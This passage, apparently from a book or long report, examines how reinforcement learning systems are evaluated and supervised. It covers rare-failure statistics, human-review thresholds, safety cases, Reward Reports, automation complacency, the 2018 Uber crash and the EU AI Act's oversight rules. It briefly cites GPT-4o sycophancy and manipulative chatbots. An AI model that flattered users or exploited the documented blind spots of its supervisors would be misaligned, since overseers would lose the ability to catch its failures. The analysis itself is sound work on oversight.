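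The formula depends on b, the probability of the doctors' choices, which an analyst has to estimate from records that may leave out what the doctors knew. For example, a doctor may raise a dose because the patient looks grey, but the database doesn't record the patient's colour. Gazi and colleagues list newer methods that use additional variables to correct for such hidden causes, though these methods also require assumptions.

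In the HeartSteps trials, the app made random choices, so the researchers knew the exact probability of each one. Policies are still hard to evaluate over long sequences of decisions, which is one reason to evaluate short-term effects first. In the first trial, a policy that always sent a suggestion would have matched 60% of the app's individual decisions, but only about one in 27,000 sequences of 20 decisions.

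Another approach is to fit a model of what each action leads to and use it to predict the new policy's results. This uses every record, but the prediction is only as good as the model. Doubly robust methods combine the two approaches. For a single decision, the estimate is

Q̂(s, new action) + w × [actual reward − Q̂(s, recorded action)]

where Q̂ is the model's prediction. If the model is right, its errors average out to zero and the second term has no effect on average. If the model is wrong but the weights are right, the second term corrects it. With enough data, the method therefore works if either part is right. It offers no such protection when both are wrong, and over a long treatment the weights can still become enormous.

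When data is limited, many offline training methods keep the policy close to past decisions or assign low value estimates to actions that rarely appear in the records. The resulting policy is easier to evaluate and probably safer, but it is less likely to find a better treatment.

### Failures too rare to see

Even without a long sequence of decisions, testing reveals little about rare failures. A robot that fails a quarter of the time would still get through ten trials without a mistake in about one set of trials out of 18. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence:

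p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

| Trials without a failure | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

HIL-SERL's robots succeeded in all 100 trials of every task, but they could still fail about three times in every hundred attempts. That rate may be acceptable for a robot that installs memory cards, but not for one that hands tools to people. To show that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a company needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 4,700 in total.

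These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose a laboratory tests a robot ten times with each of ten bottles. If success depends entirely on the shape of the bottle, the 100 trials provide only as much information as ten, and the limit goes back up to 26%. Results also apply only to the version tested. A controller that retrains every night, as BCOOLER did, would strictly need a new set of trials after each retraining.

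Simulators can speed up the search for failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues used failures of earlier, weaker versions of a policy to predict where the finished version might fail. They tested it more often in those situations, then reweighted the results to keep the estimated failure rate correct. In simulated driving and humanoid control, this took minutes to hours instead of days. But the method depends on the weaker versions failing in similar ways, and it can find only failures that the simulator can produce. For example, if simulated pedestrians never run back for a dropped phone, the search can't show how the car would respond to a pedestrian who did.

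### Are the simulated people realistic?

Researchers can build a simulator of people from past data. Gazi and colleagues describe one that takes a person's current situation and the software's action, finds the most similar cases in the records and picks one of their outcomes. Others fit a simple model to each participant. Many of these simulators fail to capture how people get tired of a message they have seen too often, because the next outcome depends only on the current situation and action.

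Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a walking suggestion adds 200 steps if the app sent nothing the day before, but only 20 if it did. In an earlier trial, the app decided by coin toss each day, so the average suggestion added 110 steps. A simulator that ignores yesterday's message will use that average every time. Over ten days, it gives these results for two policies:

| Policy | Extra steps in the simulator | Extra steps in reality |
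|---|---|---|
| Suggest a walk every day | 1,100 | 380 |
| Suggest a walk every other day | 550 | 1,000 |

The simulator exactly matches the average effect in the old trial but still leads to the wrong policy. Adding yesterday's message to the simulated person's state would fix this example. But real people may also react to last week's messages or a bad night's sleep, and each detail added to the state leaves fewer similar cases in the records to learn from.

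Large pretrained models may help because they bring in knowledge from outside a small trial. Researchers already use language models to play users, as in the experiments with manipulative chatbots, and have tested medical agents on simulated patients. Gazi and colleagues note that little work has used pretrained models to design deployed RL systems where data are scarce. But a simulated patient can sound convincing while being much more honest, forgiving or willing to wait than a real one.

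A good test of a simulator would be to predict the results of a deployment and compare them with what happens, much as the Nashville team compared simulated traffic with real rush hours. In the JITAI-Twin framework, which grew out of HeartSteps, researchers update a simulated population after each deployment and use it to choose the algorithm for the next. This gives them only one real check per deployment. If a prediction is wrong, they may not be able to tell whether the simulator was bad or the participants, sensors or messages had changed.

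### Testing the person and the policy together

A person who checks or corrects a policy's work also needs testing. If a policy is right 75% of the time and a reviewer checks some of its answers, their joint success rate depends on which answers she checks and how often she gets those right.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, offer a way to evaluate this combination. They designed it for AI agents that do professional work, and tested it on language-model agents and not on deep RL controllers. In their test, an agent finishes a case and states how confident it is. If its confidence is below a threshold, the case goes to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

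R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the success rate among those, and h is the success rate among reviewed cases.

The evaluators choose the cheapest threshold that meets a reliability target on one set of cases, then test it unchanged on another. The arrangement qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its reliability in the second test reaches the target. Without the second test, a threshold could look good only because it suited the cases used to choose it.

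The team tried 16 agents on 750 clinical audits, which asked questions such as whether a patient's kidneys had failed within 48 hours of a scan. The target was 76% reliability. In this selection of results, the first column comes from the 375 cases used to set the threshold and the others from the remaining 375:

| Agent | Accuracy without review | Share sent to review | Estimated reliability with review | Lower confidence limit | Qualifies? |
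|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90% | 90% | Only with every case reviewed |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review. Its stated confidence was worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, so there were few thresholds to choose from, and none short of full review met the target. Across the 16 agents, accuracy had almost no correlation with how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A company that chose an agent by its accuracy could therefore pay for much more review than it expected.

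However, no clinician reviewed any of these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, which is why Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate is exactly 90%. READY can use measured review results, but the team left measuring them to future work. If reviewers were right only 70% of the time, Sonnet 5's estimated reliability would fall to about 80%, which still meets the target, and GPT-5.4's would fall to about 75%, below it.

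The team reports that reviewers would have to be at least 67.7% accurate for the arrangement with Sonnet 5 to qualify, and at least 80.5% accurate for the one with GPT-5.4. A company can compare its own reviewers' accuracy with these figures. It should measure that accuracy on the cases the agent passes to them, because those are likely to be harder than average and reviewers may do worse on them.

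READY also treats all failures alike unless the evaluators add a limit on serious ones. They can, for example, limit the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, so that many trivial successes cannot make up for a few disasters.

Human oversight is harder to evaluate in robots and cooling plants because an operator who takes over changes everything that happens next. In the audits, the agent had finished before anyone decided whether to review its work, so the team could try many thresholds on the same saved answers. Chatrath and colleagues say that when operators can intervene partway through, evaluators must run or simulate the person and the software together, which the researchers have not yet tried on a large scale. To show that operators miss fewer than 3% of dangerous situations, a company would have to put them through about 100 staged ones without a single miss.

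### What happens after release

Test results can also go out of date. Gazi and colleagues describe deployment as a cycle in which the software learns while in use, people analyse the data, and they then redesign the software and redeploy it. Besides HeartSteps, they cite recent trials of apps that use reinforcement learning, including one for diabetes and mental health and another for cannabis use.

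In such a trial, researchers usually have to fix the learning algorithm and its settings in advance, because changing them midway could invalidate the results. The policy still changes as the app learns. The trial therefore tests the algorithm, which may arrive at a different policy when the next group of people starts using the app.

How the app learns also affects how much researchers can find out afterwards. If it settles on one option and tries the alternative only 5% of the time, 1,000 decisions provide about 50 examples of the alternative. The fixed 60–40 odds of the first HeartSteps trial would provide 400.

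Analysis is also harder when the algorithm learns from all users at once. If early users respond well to evening messages, the app may send later users more of them. One person's treatment then depends on other people's reactions, so standard methods, which assume that participants are independent, can make the results look more certain than they are. Statisticians have worked out corrections for some simple algorithms, but Gazi and colleagues say that better methods are still needed for analyzing many practical ones.

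A deployer also needs to know when old evidence no longer applies. Under READY's useful rule for known changes, a company that changes only its reliability target or its assumptions about reviewers can recalculate from the saved results, but it must rerun the tests after a material change to the agent, its tools or the kind of cases. Gradual changes that nobody announces, such as users getting bored or reviewers getting careless, are harder to handle. Chatrath and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring but do not specify what should trigger a new evaluation. Gazi and colleagues find little systematic knowledge of how well methods that reuse old data work when the population or technology changes, and call for shared benchmarks in health care.

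### Building a safety case

Someone has to decide whether the many partial tests together justify using the system. Engineers in safety-critical industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) outlines a safety case whose top claim is that the reinforcement learning system is acceptably safe. Before arguing for this claim, the designers must define "acceptably safe", the system and the environment in which it will work.

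Four smaller claims support the top one. The cooling controllers show what evidence for each might look like:

| Claim | Possible evidence for a cooling controller |
|---|---|
| The system is in a safe configuration now | Limits on its settings, and tests of the current version |
| It can change its behaviour safely as it learns | Tests that each retrained version must pass before use |
| It can move safely into a fail-safe state | Records of handovers to the conventional program |
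| The fail-safe state is itself safe | The conventional program's operating history |

This structure makes gaps easy to find, such as when a company has excellent tests of the current policy but no evidence about the handover. Bragg and Habli also point out that a traditional safety case depends on predictions made during design, and is weaker if the system or its surroundings stop behaving as predicted. For a system that learns, they want monitoring that detects warning signs before an accident, and they discuss safety cases that people or software update during operation.

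Their outline leaves out the evidence for the four claims and some hard questions they raise, such as whose values should decide what counts as acceptable. They also warn that too many constraints could make a system less safe by preventing an unusual action that would have avoided harm.

In *Assuring the Safety of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Festor, Jia, Habli and colleagues (2022) supplied evidence of this kind for the sepsis policy. They used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazards in treating sepsis, then counted how often the policy's recommendations and the doctors' decisions fell into each. The policy's recommendations did so less often than the doctors' decisions for three hazards, with no significant difference for the fourth. Retraining the policy with a reward that discouraged hazardous choices improved its safety on these measures without reducing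 its estimated performance.

This test avoids the problem of shrinking records because researchers can use every record. To check whether a policy would recommend a dangerous dose, they need only the patient's recorded condition, not what would have happened after the dose. But the test covers only hazards that somebody has defined, and it cannot show that more patients would survive under the policy.

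### Reward Reports

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough to use. Gilbert and colleagues proposed another document, the Reward Report, in their 2022 white paper. A Reward Report records what the designers want the system to optimize and how their choices change over time, whereas a model card describes a trained model and a datasheet describes a set of data.

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, give a full template with six sections. These are some of the things it asks for:

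| Section | What the designers must record |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, when this reward is in use, and whom to contact |
| Optimization intent | Why they chose a learning system, what is in the reward, and what they will monitor but leave out of it |
| Institutional interface | Whose interests are affected, and how people can contest a decision |
| Implementation | How they measure the reward, what they left outside the model, and how often they retrain |
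| Evaluation | How they tested the system, and how far those tests apply to real use |
| System maintenance | When they will review the report, what would trigger an earlier review, and a log of changes |

The last section is the most distinctive. For the imaginary video app, the designers might write that they will review the reward if more than 5% of users turn off recommendations in a month. The log would record whether that happened and what they did about it, as well as changes that look purely technical, such as a longer planning horizon.

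The main worked example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. Users could mark its replies as inappropriate or lacking context, and Meta planned to use this feedback in later versions. Gilbert and colleagues wrote the report with help from Meta's team. Its questions include which measures of performance Meta used, how often it would retrain the model, what output would make it take the chatbot offline and who could veto its public operation. A test score for the language model would not provide any of this information. The paper's appendix has further examples covering a game-playing system, film recommendations and traffic control.

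These examples show that people can fill in the template, but not that any company has changed a decision because of it. In *Three seasons of RL*, a blog post written with Nathan Lambert, Gilbert calls the reports an initial solution and suggests that their adoption depends on clearing up confusion about what reinforcement learning does in modern AI. Gilbert and Lambert name no company that uses the reports.

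A simpler obstacle may be the legal risk to companies that write the reports. In the white paper, Gilbert and colleagues want courts and regulators to use the reports as "design receipts". If a company has written down that a longer horizon might lead a system to manipulate users, it will find it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm. That would help the people harmed, but it gives the company a reason to write vaguely or publish nothing. The template is therefore more likely to work if a regulator requires it and checks the answers.

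A more basic objection is that documentation does not measure anything. A designer can list a monitoring metric without ever collecting the data, or write a confident paragraph about tests that were too small. Some of the template's questions also have no good answer yet. For example, nobody can say how well a simulation predicts real use without comparing the two.

Writing down a threshold before release still has some value, even though the objection is right about what a report can prove. If OpenAI had filled in a form listing what it would monitor outside the reward, it might have noticed before the GPT-4o update that it had no test for sycophancy. A written threshold would also have made it harder to release the model despite testers' doubts, if somebody had measured sycophancy and had the authority to stop the release.

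## Does a human supervisor make the system safer?

The operators of the cooling system BCOOLER could switch it off, and the people who trained robot arms could take over at any moment. Both arrangements depend on a person noticing the problem in time and responding correctly. Many companies rely on people in the same way for newer systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate their work.

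Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied people who monitor machines, first radar operators and later pilots, plant operators and drivers. They have found that people do this job badly under some common conditions. Most of the machines were much simpler than a deep RL policy, but the supervisor's job was similar.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) looked at factories and power plants where a computer did the routine work and an operator handled the rest. Designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they still leave people the tasks they couldn't automate, which tend to be the hardest.

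One such task is watching for rare faults. Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write readings in a log does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. A good controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pump is wearing out, the controller may open a valve slightly wider each day, and the temperature will look normal until the valve can open no further.

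The operator also has to judge whether the computer's decisions are right, even though the company installed the computer because it decides better or faster than a person. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". For example, an operator might well have overruled BCOOLER's odd but correct chiller setting.

Taking over is harder still. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator brings a plant to a new level smoothly, in a few moves, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent several years only watching may perform like a novice. The operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's behavior, but a supervisor who has to act at once has no time for that. The plant is also probably behaving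 strangely, since that is usually why someone has to take over.

Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get so little practice. She also noted that the first supervisors of automated plants had learned by running them manually, and that their successors would lack that experience.

### Missing what rarely happens

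The half-hour figure comes from experiments by the British psychologist Norman Mackworth in the 1940s. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and pressed a key whenever it made a double step, which happened 12 times every half-hour. They missed about 16% of these in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in the second.

People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for target objects in images like those from a baggage scanner. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes the effects of both time and rarity as well documented.

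People also tend to watch a reliable machine less closely. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while software monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about 82% of the faults the software missed when its reliability kept changing, but only about 33% when its reliability stayed constant. The difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes. When volunteers only had to watch the gauges, they caught most faults in either case, so at least over short sessions, they missed faults because they had other work to do.

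*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar pattern among people using AI agents to write code. These users caught hidden defects more often immediately after an obvious failure, but much of that advantage disappeared if the agent did something correctly between the failure and the defect.

### Following a machine that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. It can lead them to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm, or to do something harmful because the machine recommended it.

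In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested students on a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of a set of events, compared with 59% for students whose aid failed to announce those events. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

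Experienced supervisors are less likely to be misled by a system's mistakes, but they still often are. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

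Some field evidence also points to skill loss. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors working without the AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

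For sudden takeovers, the range of reaction times matters more than the average. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people in a driving simulator resume control when prompted. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when there was no emergency. A ten-second handover would give most of these drivers enough time, but not all.

### A better policy and a less safe system

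These effects can cancel out an improvement in the policy. Imagine three policies for the same job, with a supervisor for the first two:

| Policy | Failures in 10,000 runs | Share the supervisor catches | Failures that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 (one in 100) | 95% | 5 |
| B | 20 (one in 500) | 60% | 8 |
| C | 2 (one in 5,000) | No supervisor | 2 |

Policy B fails a fifth as often as policy A, but its supervisor rarely sees a failure and misses 40% of them instead of 5%. The number that get through is

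failures × share the supervisor misses

so B's supervised system is less safe, with eight failures to A's five. To match A, B's supervisor would have to catch 75%.

This reversal has limits. Policy C fails so seldom that it is safer alone than either of the others with a supervisor. If a supervisor always caught 60% of failures, any policy that failed less than once in 800 runs would make a safer system than policy A does. The danger is greatest with policies in between, which are good enough to make their supervisors relax but still fail too often to run alone.

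The percentages are assumptions, though the experiments make them plausible. Baggage searchers missed 30% of targets when targets appeared in only one image out of 100, and policy B's failures are only a fifth as frequent as those targets. A supervisor with good alarms might do much better.

A company that tests only the policies would choose B. To discover the problem, it would have to test each policy together with its supervisor, with failures as rare as they are in use. Chatrath and colleagues assumed the same reviewer accuracy for every agent, so their estimates could not show this effect.

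Supervisors can also interrupt a policy that is doing well. Suppose B's supervisor wrongly takes over in one of every 1,000 good runs and spoils the result each time. That adds about ten failures to the eight the supervisor doesn't prevent. The total of about 18 is hardly better than the 20 B would cause without a supervisor.

### Are a person and a machine better than either alone?

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes a hopeful argument for combining people with AI. If a person spots 80% of hazards and an AI system independently spots 70%, both will miss only 6% (0.2 × 0.3). Even a mediocre AI system could then prevent most of the accidents that a person alone would allow.

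The figure is a projection that assumes the person and the AI make unrelated mistakes. Automation bias makes their mistakes related, because people look less carefully when the machine has raised no alarm. If the person caught only a third of the hazards that the AI missed, the pair would miss 20%, the same as the person working alone. The paper also proposes having the AI check for hazards alongside a person who is still doing the work, which keeps that person practised and attentive, as supervising an automatic system does not.

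The broadest measurements come from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, but modestly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations tended to outperform both when the person was better at the task, and to fall short of the AI alone when the AI was better. They also fell short on decision tasks, and did better on tasks that involved creating something.

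This is discouraging for deep RL, since companies usually install a learned controller because it outperforms people. But it does not settle whether the controller needs a supervisor, because the experiments mostly measured average performance on separate questions, while a person supervises a chemical plant to prevent rare disasters. An operator who made the plant slightly less efficient every day could still be worth having if she prevented one explosion.

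### The 2018 Uber crash

The best-documented failure of a human supervisor happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The crash is evidence about supervised automation in general, since the official findings do not concern deep RL.

An Uber test car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with an operator in the driver's seat, when it hit a pedestrian on its second loop of an established test route. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. It never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. Uber had designed the system to rely on the operator in an emergency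 instead of braking hard. It had also switched off the carmaker's collision warning and automatic braking.

The operator was looking down toward her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact, when the car was less than 20 metres from the woman, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it. It found that the operator was not tired or intoxicated, and that inexperience or unfamiliarity with the system played no part. It called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk or taken effective steps against it.

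Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, and that the unit running the tests had no formal safety plan. Uber later made the car maker's warning and braking systems available while its own software was driving. The company told investigators that its newer software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Both changes make safety depend less on one person's attention.

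### Who gets the blame

The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It said the contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, but in 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation.

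The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones" in her 2019 paper of the same name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the company and its technology.

The Uber operator fits the description only partly, because she could have prevented the crash by watching the road. But after forty years of research, such a lapse was predictable. Punishing her may deter other operators from looking at their phones, but it leaves them with the same monotonous job. A company also has less reason to install automatic braking or pay for a second operator if it pays little of the cost when a supervisor fails.

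### Does requiring a supervisor do more harm than good?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, thinks that laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that requiring oversight makes flawed algorithms look acceptable and lets agencies and sellers avoid responsibility for the harm they cause. Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the task and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public would then have a chance to reject the algorithm.

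Green's proposal puts the burden of proof in a sensible place, but it would be slow. It suits a tool for deciding welfare claims better than a controller that a factory wants to update every night. His argument also depends on people being generally bad at oversight, and there are exceptions. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had caused a risk-scoring tool to show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

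Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, are concerned more with what the person is for than with whether to have one. They warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for an algorithm's weakness without asking whether anyone in that position could do so. A person may be good at judging an unusual case but very bad at spotting one wrong answer among the thousands a machine produces.

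The three authors disagree about how far to trust algorithms, which makes their shared advice more persuasive. They want lawmakers to state the person's role, such as correcting errors, giving reasons for a decision, slowing the process down or taking responsibility. The law should then regulate the whole system of people, machines and organisation, as they say it does for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. This would have caught the main problem in Tempe, where one person was relied on for emergency braking.

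Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents makes people worse at it ("oversight degrades the overseer"). Agents ask for approval so often that users stop reading what they approve. Experienced programmers come to trust that an agent will do what its plan says, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Over time, people who delegate their work may lose the skills they need to check it.

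One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives its user a document to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise steps in a long plan that is already under way. This difference is real, but it does not show that the damage is lasting. Much of their evidence for lasting damage comes from users' own accounts and early studies, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The Polish bowel examinations are better evidence because they measure performance at work, though they cover only a few months.

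Other researchers think oversight can work if the supervisor meets certain conditions. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) summarises four proposed by Sterz and colleagues. Supervisors need to know enough about the system and the effects of intervening, have the power to change what the system does, be in control of their own actions, and want to do the job properly. Fatigue or threats can take away their self-control, and poor working conditions can weaken their motivation. In fast-moving systems they also need enough time, since a brake pedal gives a driver no real power half a second before a crash.

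The hotline staff probably met most of these conditions. They had time to think and information about each family besides the score. The Uber operator also had the knowledge and the controls, and she was not tired. But she lacked a reason to keep looking after many loops of the same route in which the car had mostly driven itself. A company can therefore meet the four conditions at the start of a shift and lose one during it. Green and the optimists disagree less about psychology than about whether organisations will pay to maintain those conditions for years while nothing goes wrong.

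### Which remedies have people tested?

Mackworth found that people doing a simple watching task did not get worse at it when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and rotation between tasks to prevent this decline, but they have not tested either on people who supervise AI agents. Half-hour rotation would also require two people for every post, which few companies would accept for a system they bought to save labour.

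Operators can also stay in practice by doing the work themselves. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or a simulator if that was impractical. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested the idea in a flight simulation. After volunteers took back an automated task for ten minutes, they caught more of the automation's failures. For a plant with dozens of linked settings, a simulator is more realistic because manual control might waste energy or be unsafe.

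Drills can counter the effects of rarity as well as the loss of skill. In a 2007 study, Wolfe and colleagues gave baggage searchers short bursts of practice in which targets were frequent and feedback was immediate. The searchers then missed fewer rare targets in ordinary searching. But trainers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies, because it makes little sense to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

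The planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues recommend are compatible with Bainbridge's advice if they never reach the real process. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to make a computer fail more often on purpose, since operators would stop trusting it. Airport scanners, for example, insert pictures of weapons into images of real bags and notify the screener afterwards that the weapons weren't real. A cooling plant could similarly show operators a recorded fault on a training screen, but it should not let the real water get warm.

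Warning people about automation bias only partly helps. Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt (2000) found that volunteers trained about it became less likely to follow wrong advice but no better at noticing events that the computer did not report. In the same study, two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as individuals did. A second operator in the Uber car might have objected to the phone, but might not have been watching the road either.

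Some designs make people think before they see the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that measures such as asking people for their own decision first reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's advice did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a company that chooses software by user satisfaction will tend to reject those designs. They also require a pause before each decision, which is impossible when the system controls a fast process.

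A newer idea is to have software direct the supervisor's attention. Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, used deep RL to train a display for someone who watches four delivery drones, each with eight readings such as battery level and wind speed. At each step the policy chooses which readings to highlight. Its reward is

−(weighted gap between the readings and what the supervisor believes) − H × (number of highlights)

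The system loses 100 points for every step that a rotor failure goes unnoticed. It loses H = 500 points per step for each highlight, because too many highlights would teach people to ignore them. Showing a highlight for one step therefore raises the score only if it makes the supervisor aware of the failure more than five steps sooner.

The display often highlighted the right thing, and in one example it removed its highlights once the supervisor had seen the problem. At other times it showed nothing when a highlight would probably have helped. Klößner and colleagues simulated the supervisor with a model of where people look instead of testing real people, and they assumed that anyone who looks at a reading knows its value from then on. Bainbridge's operators wrote down numbers without noticing them, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. Klößner and colleagues call the results preliminary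 and plan to test the display with real users.

All these remedies can backfire. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's idea to the usual solutions, arguing that any of them, including training, procedures and better design, may enlarge the problem it was meant to solve. For instance, an extra alarm may give a busy operator one more thing to silence. There are also faults too fast for a person to handle, whatever the remedy. Bainbridge wrote that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

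### What the EU's AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act will soon require human supervision of the many AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

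These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

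Many deep RL systems may never fall under Article 14. Under the July regulation, software that only optimises performance does not count as a safety component, so a controller that saves energy in an office building could fall outside the article. Machinery, which would include many factory robots, moves to separate rules that must reflect the Act's requirements by August 2028.

Where the duty does apply, the evidence supports some parts of it better than others:

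| What the Act asks for | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|
| Overseers can monitor the system and detect anomalies | People do this badly when failures are rare and they have other work; alarms and breaks help |
| They remain aware of automation bias | Training reduced the following of wrong advice, but not missed events |
| They can interpret the output correctly | This helps, but explanations can also make people trust a wrong answer |
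| They can override the system or stop it safely | This works only if they notice in time and the system has a safe state |
| They have competence, training, authority and support | These match the conditions for effective oversight, but skills fade without practice |

The Act is strictest about identifying people from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must each confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Separate confirmation matters because the two-person crews in the flight simulation worked together and did no better than individuals.

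*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for giving providers the duty to make people aware of automation bias, when the causes of that bias include how and where people use the system. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the deployer decides how long shifts last and how many screens each person watches. The paper also argues that such a duty is hard to enforce. An inspector can check that an operator attended a course, but not whether she was paying attention during a night shift.

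Article 14 does not set a minimum share of failures that an overseer must catch, or require anyone to measure the share caught. The company in the earlier example could give policy B's supervisor a clear display, a course on automation bias and a stop button, and she might still miss 40% of the failures. The unfinished standards could require providers to test each system together with the people who will oversee it, using staged failures that those people do not expect.
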